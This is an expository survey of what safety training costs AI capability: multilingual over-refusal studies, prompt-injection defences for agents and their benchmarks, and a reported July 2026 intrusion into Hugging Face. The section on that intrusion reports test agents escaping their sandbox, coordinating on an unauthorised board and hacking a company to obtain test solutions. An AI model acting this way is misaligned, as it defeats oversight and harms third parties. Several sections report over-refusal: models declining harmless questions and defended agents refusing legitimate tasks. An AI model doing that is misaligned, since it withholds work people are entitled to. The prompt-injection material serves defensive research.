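The theory makes no prediction about distribution shift. It defines capability as an average over one set of inputs, which suits benchmarks. The angles could differ on other inputs, and the same training could then reduce capability more, less or not at all. Young expects a higher tax for safety that has to hold against worst-case inputs, but does not derive this. To apply the theory to a new setting, researchers would have to measure the angles again on inputs from that setting.

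## What safety training costs on sensitive but harmless questions, in six languages

The maths and science exams in the previous section can show that safety training has damaged a model's general abilities. But they rarely give a model reason to refuse, so they don't show how safety training affects its answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) argue that standard tests of usefulness miss this effect for the same reason. They used questions that do trigger a model's safety behaviour, and asked them in six languages to find out whether the loss of usefulness is the same in each.

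### Questions that only sound dangerous

*OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for over-refusal, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for and gets no answer. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, found that several leading models of the time refused many of them, and attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon on the grounds that the question was "not meaningful".

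Yoon and colleagues took 100 questions from XSTest, 100 from OR-Bench and 100 from OR-Bench-Hard, a subset closest to the line between harmless and harmful. GPT-4o translated them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, for 1,800 questions in all. The released versions of four open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 answered each question, as did altered copies with their refusal behaviour removed. GPT-5-mini then judged which of each model's two answers was more helpful, under instructions to ignore safety policies and give no credit for refusing or moralising.

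The *safety cost* is the share of comparisons that the altered copy wins. A tie counts as half a win for each side, and a clear win counts for more than a slight one. At 50 percent, the two versions were equally helpful overall. A higher percentage means the released model was less helpful than the altered copy.

Averaging the three benchmarks gives:

| Safety cost (percent) | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
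|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 44.1 | 51.9 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 33.6 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.3 | 47.5 | 39.1 | 35.5 | 35.7 | 43.1 |

The loss from safety training was larger than in English in 15 of the 20 cases. The average difference was 19 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen2.5, but less than 1 for Llama.

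Most of the scores are below 50, though, so the released model usually gave the better answer. Gemma's released version won about 82 percent of the time in English and 63 percent in the other languages. For Gemma, then, what Yoon and colleagues call a higher cost is mostly a smaller advantage. The released version fell behind only on the hardest questions in some languages. On those questions, the altered copy won 53 percent of the time in Arabic and 54 percent in Vietnamese, compared with 24 percent in English.

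### Protection in the same languages

To measure the safety gain, Yoon and colleagues gave both versions of each model a set of harmful requests and counted the unsafe answers. The gain is the difference between the two rates:

| Safety gain (points) | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.5 | 21.6 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 25.1 |
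| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.4 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.4 | 77.5 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.1 | 72.4 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 65.1 | 70.5 |

Yoon and colleagues report that in most of the languages other than English, safety training brings a "double penalty" of greater losses on harmless questions and weaker protection. These two tables show both in 10 of 20 cases, but in seven of those the gain in protection falls short of the English gain by less than 3 points. The clearest examples are from Llama, whose released version gave unsafe answers to 7.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 15.2 percent in Arabic and 16.2 percent in Vietnamese.

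Gemma and Qwen2.5 protected users about equally well in all six languages, but their answers to harmless questions did worse against the altered copy's outside English than in English. The tradeoff between safety and capability was therefore steeper outside English, because of the drop in relative answer quality alone. The exact amount of capability lost for a given amount of safety can't be calculated from win rates, which measure how often an answer was worse but not how much worse.

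By contrast, Qwen3's loss from safety training was smaller in three languages than in English. The gap was wider in separate runs with step-by-step reasoning switched off, where the loss was 57 percent in English and between 44 and 56 percent in the other languages. Yoon and colleagues argue that Qwen3 lost less in other languages because its safety behaviour often failed to activate.

Korean fits this explanation. On the hardest questions, Qwen3 refused 9 percent of harmless requests in Korean and 17 percent in English, and the altered copy won far less often in Korean (27 percent against 48). But Qwen3 also gave unsafe answers to 10.2 percent of harmful requests in Korean and 6.7 percent in English. Korean speakers therefore lost less helpfulness partly because they got less protection, which a comparison of helpfulness alone would miss. Arabic fits less well, because the loss of helpfulness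 was just as small there and the rate of unsafe answers, 7.0 percent, was almost the same as in English.

### Refusals and thinner answers

Refusals are easy to count, but a model can also answer a question and leave out information. The table compares the safety cost with *extra refusals*, the number of questions per 100 that the released model refused beyond those the altered copy refused. In each cell, the first figure is for English and the second is the average of the other five languages.

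| English → other languages | Gemma-3: safety cost | Gemma-3: extra refusals | Qwen2.5: safety cost | Qwen2.5: extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 21 → 35 | 14 → 15 | 35 → 39 | 2 → 4 |
| OR-Bench | 8 → 27 | 1 → 7 | 19 → 33 | 1 → 4 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 24 → 48 | 22 → 42 | 32 → 46 | 11 → 22 |

On OR-Bench-Hard, Gemma's loss in win rate from safety training grew by 24 points, and its extra refusals grew by 20 points. Since one more refusal per 100 questions can turn at most about one win into a loss, refusals could explain most of the increase. On OR-Bench, the loss grew by about 20 points and extra refusals by only 6, so most of the increase came from questions that both versions answered, which a count of refusals would miss.

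Yoon and colleagues give an example of each kind of loss. Llama refused to discuss historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them, while the altered copy described five. The judge strongly preferred the second answer, even though the judge corrected several historical details in it. In the other example, a question about how to test security cameras, Qwen2.5's released version listed 10 checks and the altered copy listed 14, including one for cameras that turn and zoom. The judge slightly preferred the longer list, which is a very small loss and might be due to chance.

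Whether a question is harmless is partly a matter of opinion. Someone who thinks a model should decline to explain how bombs were made would count the refusal of the explosives question as a safety gain.

Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the judge's reasons for preferring one answer when neither version refused. The most common were that the preferred answer had more usable steps or examples, or covered more of the subject, followed by accuracy and clarity. The researchers conclude that safety training suppresses detail and accuracy. The labels don't fully support this conclusion, because they describe whichever answer won, and for Gemma the released version usually won. The gap between refusals and the overall loss from safety training on OR-Bench is better evidence that answers get relatively less detailed or worse outside English.

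### Is the altered copy a fair baseline?

The ideal baseline would be a model trained only to be helpful, but companies rarely release one, and removing refusals from a safety-trained model can damage its other abilities. Gemma's average on a multilingual set of ordinary tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2 after its refusals were removed, which may partly explain why the altered copy lost so many comparisons. Llama's altered copy gave unsafe answers to only about a third of harmful requests, compared with more than four fifths for Gemma's, so the alteration seems to have left much of Llama's safety behaviour in place. This may partly explain why Llama's results differed little between languages.

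Damage to the altered copy distorts the comparison between languages only if it is worse in some languages than in others. To check, Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 ordinary requests that should not trigger any safety behaviour:

| Extra cost outside English (points) | Sensitive questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.9 | −0.1 |

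If the extra loss on ordinary questions captures the alteration's side effects, subtracting it leaves about 13 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen2.5. This is the same double subtraction as in the four-cell comparison. It removes Qwen2.5's effect in one language, Chinese, where the extra loss was 5.6 points on sensitive questions and 7.1 on ordinary ones.

Answer length also affects the comparison. In English, the typical answer from Gemma's altered copy was 71 percent as long as the released version's, while in other languages the two were about equally long. A judge biased toward longer answers would therefore have favoured the released version in English. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of answers of similar length, the extra loss fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. That restriction also excludes most refusals, which tend to be short, so it removes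 some of the real loss along with the bias.

The judge was fairly reliable. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese rated about 100 pairs of answers apiece. When both the person and the judge picked a winner, they picked the same one 88 to 93 percent of the time. With a stronger judge, GPT-5.2, the gaps between languages were slightly smaller, but the languages ranked in the same order. Translating the answers back into English before judging them changed the average result by less than a point.

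### Is another language a distribution shift?

The questions keep their meaning in translation, so the experiment changes little besides the language. Native speakers of Korean and Chinese rated the translations about 4.8 out of 5 for fidelity, though translated English questions may still differ from what people in Seoul or Hanoi would ask. None of the languages was new to the models, even if one like Vietnamese was less common than English in their training as a whole. Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 in particular had extensive multilingual training.

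A question in another language may be less familiar to the safeguard. Developers do much of their safety training in English, and *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that models cannot reliably apply what they learn from safety data in widely used languages to other languages without safety examples in those languages. Similarly, the test images in the CLIP experiments were unfamiliar mainly relative to the pictures used to train the defence.

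Familiarity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Llama didn't consistently do best in the languages that Meta officially supports. Yoon and colleagues point to Thai, a supported language in which Llama's cost and protection were close to those in English. But their full results also include French, another supported language, where Llama's average cost was 60 percent, higher than in any of the six main languages. Chinese, which Meta doesn't officially support, had the lowest cost of all.

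The cleanest test of the effect of language goes against the hypothesis. Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. They then trained one copy on 20,000 more examples of that kind and the other on 20,000 safety examples in English. The first copy is a proper unprotected baseline because no refusals had to be removed afterwards.

| | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Thai |
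|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cost (percent) | 57.9 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 41.4 | 39.5 |

English safety training made the model less helpful on sensitive questions in English and more helpful in the other four languages. (Korean is missing because the small models wrote broken Korean.) This is probably because the model learned to be cautious mainly in the language of the safety examples. If so, the protection may also have been weaker in the other languages, but Yoon and colleagues do not report unsafe answers for this pair. They used the pair to check their method on the Qwen3 family, and the loss of helpfulness was again largest in English. The result does not confirm the larger losses they found for Gemma and Qwen2.5 in other languages.

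### Over-refusal in 2026

Leading models now refuse very few harmless questions in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results for several models on harmless and harmful requests in seven languages. Each model was tested with no added instructions and with the Claude.ai website's system prompt, standing instructions that include some about safety.

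| Without → with the system prompt (percent) | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 → 0.34 | 94.7 → 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 96.3 → 98.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 → 1.54 | 96.7 → 99.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01 → 0.59 | 96.9 → 99.5 |

The system prompt added about 0.07 points of over-refusal per point of safety for Fable 5.1 and about 0.38 for Sonnet 5. Results can be less favourable in a particular field. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests on cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones.

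Anthropic combines the results for all seven languages, so these figures can't show whether over-refusal is more common in some of them. It can't be very common in any, because even if all of Fable 5.1's refusals were in one language, the rate there would be only about 2.4 percent, assuming each language had the same number of requests. *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences in how that model handled harmful requests across the same languages. Neither result measures whether the models' answers were less detailed.

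Anthropic also ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in production, such as classifiers that block or redirect requests about biology and cybersecurity. Outside companies tested Claude Fable 5 in June with those safeguards on. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that about 8 percent of tasks in its general index went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of those tasks were science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported that nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. Some of those refusals may have been warranted, so this is not a rate of over-refusal. But Fable 5's 0.01 percent was measured without the production safeguards, so it doesn't describe the service that people were using.

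Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a safeguard that at first deliberately made Fable 5 less effective on some requests about developing advanced language models, without refusing them. Counting refusals would have missed this effect. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After the launch, it announced that it would instead visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

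## Language-model agents trained to resist injected instructions

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as an email account or a file system, to carry out a task, whereas the models in the previous section only wrote answers. To pay a bill, for example, an agent might open a file, read the amount and send the money. At each step the model calls a tool, and the result is added to the text it reads before the next step.

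An *injected instruction*, also called a prompt injection, is text that someone places in a web page, email or file to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions. This training reduces capability to the extent that it makes the agent fail to do harmless work.

### Learning which instruction to follow

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, build their training examples from ordinary requests. In one, the user wants a Python function, and the accompanying data describes its purpose, which is to check whether a number is prime. The method adds an unrelated question to the end of the data: "Do dinosaurs exist?" The good response is the Python function, and the bad one is that dinosaurs are extinct. Training minimises

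L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here x is the input, y_w the good response and y_l the bad one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π_ref is the original model's probability, β is 0.1, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the good response becomes 1,000 times as likely as before and the bad one becomes one-thousandth as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

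In SecAlign's training data, the preferred response answers the user rather than refusing, so a model that learned exactly this would lose nothing on harmless tasks. In the original tests, SecAlign caused no apparent drop in the scores of Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B on 805 single requests, and it cut the success rate of the strongest attacks from 97 to 8 percent and from 89 to 1 percent.

### Single answers against agent tasks

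Some of the same researchers later found a large loss of capability that those tests had not detected. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) compared an undefended Llama-3.3-70B with versions trained by SecAlign and by a new method, also called Meta-SecAlign. The first three rows of the table cover tests that require a single answer. AgentDojo has 97 agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and WASP has 37 tasks on websites.

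| Score without attacks (percent) | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four knowledge and reasoning exams (average) | 72.3 | 70.4 | 71.6 |
| AlpacaEval2 (general requests) | 44.2 | 38.7 | 44.7 |
| SEP (general requests) | 62.1 | 51.6 | 60.4 |
| AgentDojo | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| WASP | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |

SecAlign lost 2 points on the exams and 54 on AgentDojo, where the number of completed tasks fell from 58 to 6. (On WASP it completed six fewer tasks, which could be chance.)

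The usefulness lost per point of safety gained rose even more. On SEP, SecAlign cut the success rate of injected instructions from 99.7 to 12.4 percent and lost 10.5 points of usefulness, or 0.12 points for each point of safety. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate from 14.7 percent to zero and lost 53.6 points, or 3.6 for each point of safety. The two usefulness scores measure different things, since SEP's is a win rate against another model's answers, but a thirtyfold difference is hard to dismiss. Part of the difference arises because the undefended agent on AgentDojo seldom followed injected instructions, which left less safety to gain. The zero success rate is also less impressive than it looks, because an agent that does almost nothing will not follow an attacker's instructions either.

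SecAlign's training examples were all single requests, so agent tasks were a distribution shift for the safeguard, as flowers and car models were for TeCoA. SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, a system prompt with its own instructions comes first and the user's request comes last, so the model ignored the request and often wrote nothing.

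Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected instructions at the start of the data. It also trains the model on its own answers, whereas SecAlign used answers from an older model. Both changes were necessary, since the AgentDojo score was 15.5 percent with either one alone. The benefit of self-written answers fits what Xie and colleagues found when they had models restate safety examples in their own words.

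Meta-SecAlign's score of 84.5 percent is far above the undefended model's, but that is no reason to expect a negative cost elsewhere. The undefended Llama often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in a loop. The training removed both faults, and Chen and colleagues don't know why. Three other models give a better idea of the cost:

| Undefended → Meta-SecAlign | AgentDojo tasks completed (percent) | Injected instructions that succeeded (percent) | Average loss on six single-answer tests (points) |
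|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3 → 42.3 | 3.4 → 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7 → 87.6 | 26.7 → 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 56.7 → 54.6 | 4.9 → 1.2 | 1.0 |

The losses on AgentDojo amount to one or two tasks out of 97. Moving from single answers to agent tasks therefore barely affected models trained with SecAlign's successor, although it ruined the performance of a model trained with SecAlign itself.

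Other teams' results for the newer method are less favourable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, tested the 8-billion-parameter version on AgentDojo. It completed 25 percent of harmless banking tasks, the same as the undefended model, but 28.6 percent of Slack tasks, compared with the undefended model's 52.4 percent. There are only 21 Slack tasks, so the difference is five tasks.

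Preserving a model's capability is less useful if the protection fails against new attacks. In *SecOPD* (2026), Meta-SecAlign averaged 88.5 percent on seven benchmarks, slightly above the undefended model's 88.1, but an attack that adapts to the defence succeeded 94 percent of the time. The paper's own training method reduced the attack's success rate to 9 percent and kept the benchmark average at 88.1. A rival method, GRPO, was also more secure than Meta-SecAlign but lowered the average to 83.1. Stronger protection therefore doesn't have to reduce capability, though it can if the training method is poorly chosen.

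### Failures at the first step

The most alarming figures come from *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), which tested small Llama and Mistral models on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, with a limit of ten steps per task. The paper compared SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and StruQ, an older defence that trains a model only on good responses.

| Percent of tasks | Valid first action | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|
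| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 96.9 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 52.6 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Meta-SecAlign | 94.8 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 97.9 | 49.5 |
| Mistral-7B with StruQ | 23.7 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B with SecAlign | 53.6 | 99.0 |

Most first actions from models trained with StruQ were malformed commands, and models trained with SecAlign refused almost half the time. When asked to find a report in a folder, one replied that it could not access files, although the system prompt had listed tools for this. Agents take their first action before reading any outside content, so suspicious text in a file or web page cannot have caused these failures.

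The abstract reports timeouts on 99 percent of tasks, compared with 13 percent for baselines, but the first figure is for Mistral and the second is for Llama. Compared with the same model without a defence, SecAlign raised timeouts from 13.4 to 36.1 percent for Llama and from 49.5 to 99.0 percent for Mistral. Both increases are large, but Mistral ran out of steps on about half the tasks even without a defence.

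The paper also reports completion rates, and in every row completions and timeouts add up to 100 percent. "Completion" therefore seems to mean that the agent stopped in time, whether or not it did the task correctly. One appendix defines it as finishing with the correct result, but another counts wrong results as completions. The undefended Llama-3-8B has a completion rate of 86.6 percent, which is higher than the 80.4 percent of AgentDojo tasks that the much stronger GPT-5 completed successfully in tests by Chen and colleagues. The study's completion rates show how often agents timed out, but not how much the defences reduced correct work.

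Two features of the design probably make the loss of capability look larger than it would be in normal use. Li and Zhao inserted attack-like phrases into the tool results of harmless tasks, with a 30 percent chance at each step. These phrases can't have affected the first actions, but they may have added to the timeouts, and the training is meant to make models somewhat wary of them. Their version of SecAlign also differed from the original, which rewards doing the user's task. In the training example they print, the preferred response begins "I cannot execute instructions from file contents", and a model that learns from refusals will probably refuse more.

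Li and Zhao's false-refusal rates are even weaker evidence. They report that StruQ made Llama refuse 70.5 percent of harmless texts and SecAlign made it refuse 24.6 percent, but they used only 61 texts, chosen because undefended models accepted them and defended models refused them. The same table lists a rate of 0.2 percent for Meta-SecAlign, which can't come from 61 texts because one refusal would be 1.6 percent. That rate appears to come from a separate set of 500 harmless prompts, so it isn't comparable to the other two.

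### Small failures over many steps

Even a slight loss of reliability can matter for an agent, because one bad step may ruin the whole task. If an agent fails at 2 percent of steps and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18 percent over ten steps and 45 percent over thirty.

An undefended agent makes mistakes too. Suppose that it fails at 1 percent of steps without a safeguard and at 3 percent with one:

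| Tasks completed (percent) | 1 step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 99 | 90 | 74 | 37 |
| With the safeguard | 97 | 74 | 40 | 5 |
| Cost in points | 2 | 17 | 34 | 32 |
| Share of completed tasks lost | 2% | 18% | 46% | 87% |

The safeguard would lower the agent's score by 2 points on one-step tasks and by 34 points on thirty-step tasks, even though the individual steps are the same. On longer tasks, the drop in points levels off and then shrinks because the undefended agent also fails, but the safeguard prevents a growing share of the tasks the agent would otherwise complete.

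The formula makes a strong assumption that steps fail independently, so its estimate can be too high or too low. If an agent can retry a failed step independently of the first attempt, a 2 percent failure rate becomes 0.04 percent, and the chance of failure over thirty steps drops from 45 percent to about 1 percent. Llama with StruQ got the first action wrong on 77 percent of tasks but ran out of steps on only 20 percent, so it often recovered in this way or at least stopped in time. Retrying helps much less when the same cause keeps producing the failure. In one banking task, Mistral with SecAlign checked the balance correctly and then declined nine times in a row to make the transfer. Failures can also cluster in a few tasks that the agent would have failed anyway, so the total loss is smaller than the formula predicts.

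Longer tasks are harder even without a defence. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that undefended GPT-4o, when exposed to injected instructions, completed every two-step task but only 23.6 percent of tasks with more than ten steps. To show that a defence worsens this decline, researchers would need to measure completion rates across the same task lengths with the defence switched on.

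### When the agent needs outside instructions

Some instructions in outside content are useful. A shop's website may tell the customer to enter a code from an email, and an agent that ignores this can't finish the purchase. AgentDojo contains few such instructions. Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this and each include at least one helpful instruction.

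Most of the defences in their comparison don't retrain the model. PIGuard is a filter that looks for injected instructions in tool results. Tool Filter decides at the outset which tools the agent may use, and Progent adjusts the agent's permissions as it goes. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything else, and DRIFT also plans ahead but allows some changes. With GPT-4o, the results on AgentDyn were:

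| | Tasks completed without attacks (percent) | Injected instructions that succeeded (percent) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.3 | 37.8 | |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| PIGuard | 10.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Tool Filter | 8.3 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed about half the tasks under attack with no defence, and still completed more than half with most of the defences compared on both benchmarks. The results strongly support the hypothesis and include an undefended baseline in both conditions. However, the difference between the benchmarks is largely a change in the mix of inputs, like the examples in the first section. A defence that failed only on tasks with a change of plan, but on all of them, would fail about 6 percent of AgentDojo tasks and every AgentDyn task.

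Meta-SecAlign did much better, completing 55 percent of AgentDyn's tasks. The undefended Llama completed only 10 percent, so the comparison again has an unusually weak baseline. The defence reduced the success rate of injected instructions only from 11.9 to 9.0 percent, compared with a drop from 14.7 to 1.9 percent on AgentDojo. The undefended model probably fails at many injected tasks too, since it fails at nine in ten ordinary ones, and this would make the safety gain look smaller than it is.

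Trained models can also become reluctant to act on useful guidance. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe a password-change task in which the undefended model fetched the verification code and finished the job, while the defended one stopped and asked the user for the code, despite instructions to finish without help. Similarly, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that SecAlign-70B sent over 97 percent of permitted emails when it had broad permission, but only 85 to 88 percent in some variants where permission depended on the circumstances.

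Dhouib and colleagues tried to remove this reluctance. The model first generates tasks that can't be completed without following guidance from a tool. A copy of the model is then trained to give each next word the same probability as the original model would, whether or not the tool's output contains an injected instruction. FARE similarly trains on tampered pictures by keeping their embeddings close to the original ones. On AgentDojo with Gemma, Dhouib and colleagues' method cut the success rate of injected instructions from 39.5 to 1.0 percent and lowered the score on harmless tasks by 1 point. SecAlign++, a method closely related to Meta-SecAlign, gave similar protection but lowered that score by 7 points.

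### Can safety training make a model less safe?

In all these comparisons, the defences at least reduced the harm they were meant to prevent. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that safety training can make an agent both less capable and less safe.

Li and Zhao distinguish between harmful words and harmful actions. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise and withhold them. A command to delete user 7731 is harmful only if the user hasn't authorised it, and the model can't tell that from the command's text. They conclude that a model trained to refuse can only learn surface signs of danger, such as the word "override", and will therefore refuse harmless tasks that contain those signs and carry out harmful tasks that don't.

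The main example is a request to delete an account as part of a supposed software test. The undefended Llama refused, while the version with StruQ carried it out. Across requests with similar pretexts, the StruQ version complied 78 percent of the time and the undefended model 22 percent.

These figures come from *The Autonomy Tax*, and its choice of examples largely determines the result. Of the 289 harmful requests, it included 160 because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied, and the other 129 because they had got past several defended models. Defended models were therefore bound to do badly on this set. The paper notes that the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, not how common they are. Even so, Mistral refused slightly more requests with StruQ than without it (18.0 percent against 12.8).

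Better evidence comes from Meta-SecAlign, which Li and Zhao appear to have tested on a broader set of 500 harmful prompts. It refused 68.0 percent of them, compared with 79.6 percent for the undefended model. When Li and Zhao put the harmful text in the channel that Meta-SecAlign reserves for outside data, the difference disappeared. The drop therefore occurred when the harmful request seemed to come from the user, a threat that the defence was never meant to address. Training a model to follow its user and ignore everyone else may make it a little more obedient to a malicious user. If so, whether the training makes the agent safer overall depends on whether injected instructions or malicious users are more common.

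The broader claim, that no training of this kind can make actions safe, is harder to accept. A model has some information about authority, because it can read the user's request and, with separate channels, can tell which text came from outside. Meta-SecAlign, which relies on that information, cut the rate of successful injections on Qwen3.6-27B from 26.7 to 2.2 percent. It doesn't help much when the user never spelled out what the agent may do, the situation that worries Li and Zhao most.

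Some researchers recommend checking each action outside the model against the permissions the user has granted, and they expect this to recover capability by making defensive training unnecessary. Progent works this way, but with GPT-4o it lost 47 of 53 points on AgentDyn. With a large set of tools, it had trouble identifying which ones the agent should be allowed to use, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly everything useful.

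## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, when model safeguards blocked the defenders

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The company's security team tried to investigate with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The investigators needed a model to study an attacker's instructions closely, whereas the defences in the previous section teach agents to ignore such instructions.

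The attack began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. To measure this, OpenAI ran the models without the classifiers that normally stop such work. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents took part, according to 鲍's *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, which summarises a newspaper article by Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf.

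Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, caught the intrusion. The security team then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to establish the order of events, find out which credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first sent this material to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days such work usually takes.

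The disclosure did not name the models that blocked the work. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Wolf's article also mentions a commercial security tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Why a classifier would block a defender

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage screen for cyber misuse. A probe examines the model's internal activations on every request and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. On most interfaces, a blocked Fable request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the only effect of a false alarm is that the user gets Opus's answer instead of Fable's. This fallback did not help Hugging Face if, as DeepLearning.AI reports, Opus also blocked the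 log.

The defenders' work was legitimate under Anthropic's policy, which, SecurityBrief UK reports, lists incident response and the reverse engineering of malware as benign. But Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

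Anthropic had also just made the safeguards stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around them, and on 1 July Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Hugging Face's first alerts came ten days later, so its team probably used Fable when its safeguards were about their strictest.

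A command that steals a password is the same text in an attacker's terminal and in a defender's log. It is ambiguous in the same way as the command to delete user 7731 in the previous section. If a classifier cannot tell attackers from defenders, it can only block both or neither. If twenty defenders submit such text for every attacker, blocking it stops twenty legitimate requests for each harmful one. Changing the classifier's threshold changes the number of blocks but not that ratio.

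People can find the distinction hard too. According to SANS, a security training institute, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not tell the agents' stray benchmark code from real malware.

### How often the safeguards block everyday work

Blocks are uncommon on average. According to an early Anthropic figure reported by Tech Jacks Solutions, the classifier moved Fable 5 users to a weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Some developers replied that this average means little without knowing which requests it covers, because blocks that are rare overall may be frequent for people in a particular line of work.

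Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, because it feared that someone could use the model to develop a weapon and it could not yet separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier, released in August, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. In Anthropic's checks, the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions (dual-use knowledge can serve good or bad ends). Most of the original blocks had therefore added little protection against such questions.

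Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5. Legitimate and harmful questions in these fields are hard to tell apart. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. An outbreak of a new disease could create the same problem for virologists that the intrusion created for Hugging Face, since many more legitimate questions would fall under the blocked topics.

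Anthropic also loosened its cyber safeguards in September with Fable 5.1. To test them, it took cyber-related sessions from real traffic and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 had, but still more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The new classifier interrupts several kinds of work less often, including incident response. Fable 5.1 also lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have.

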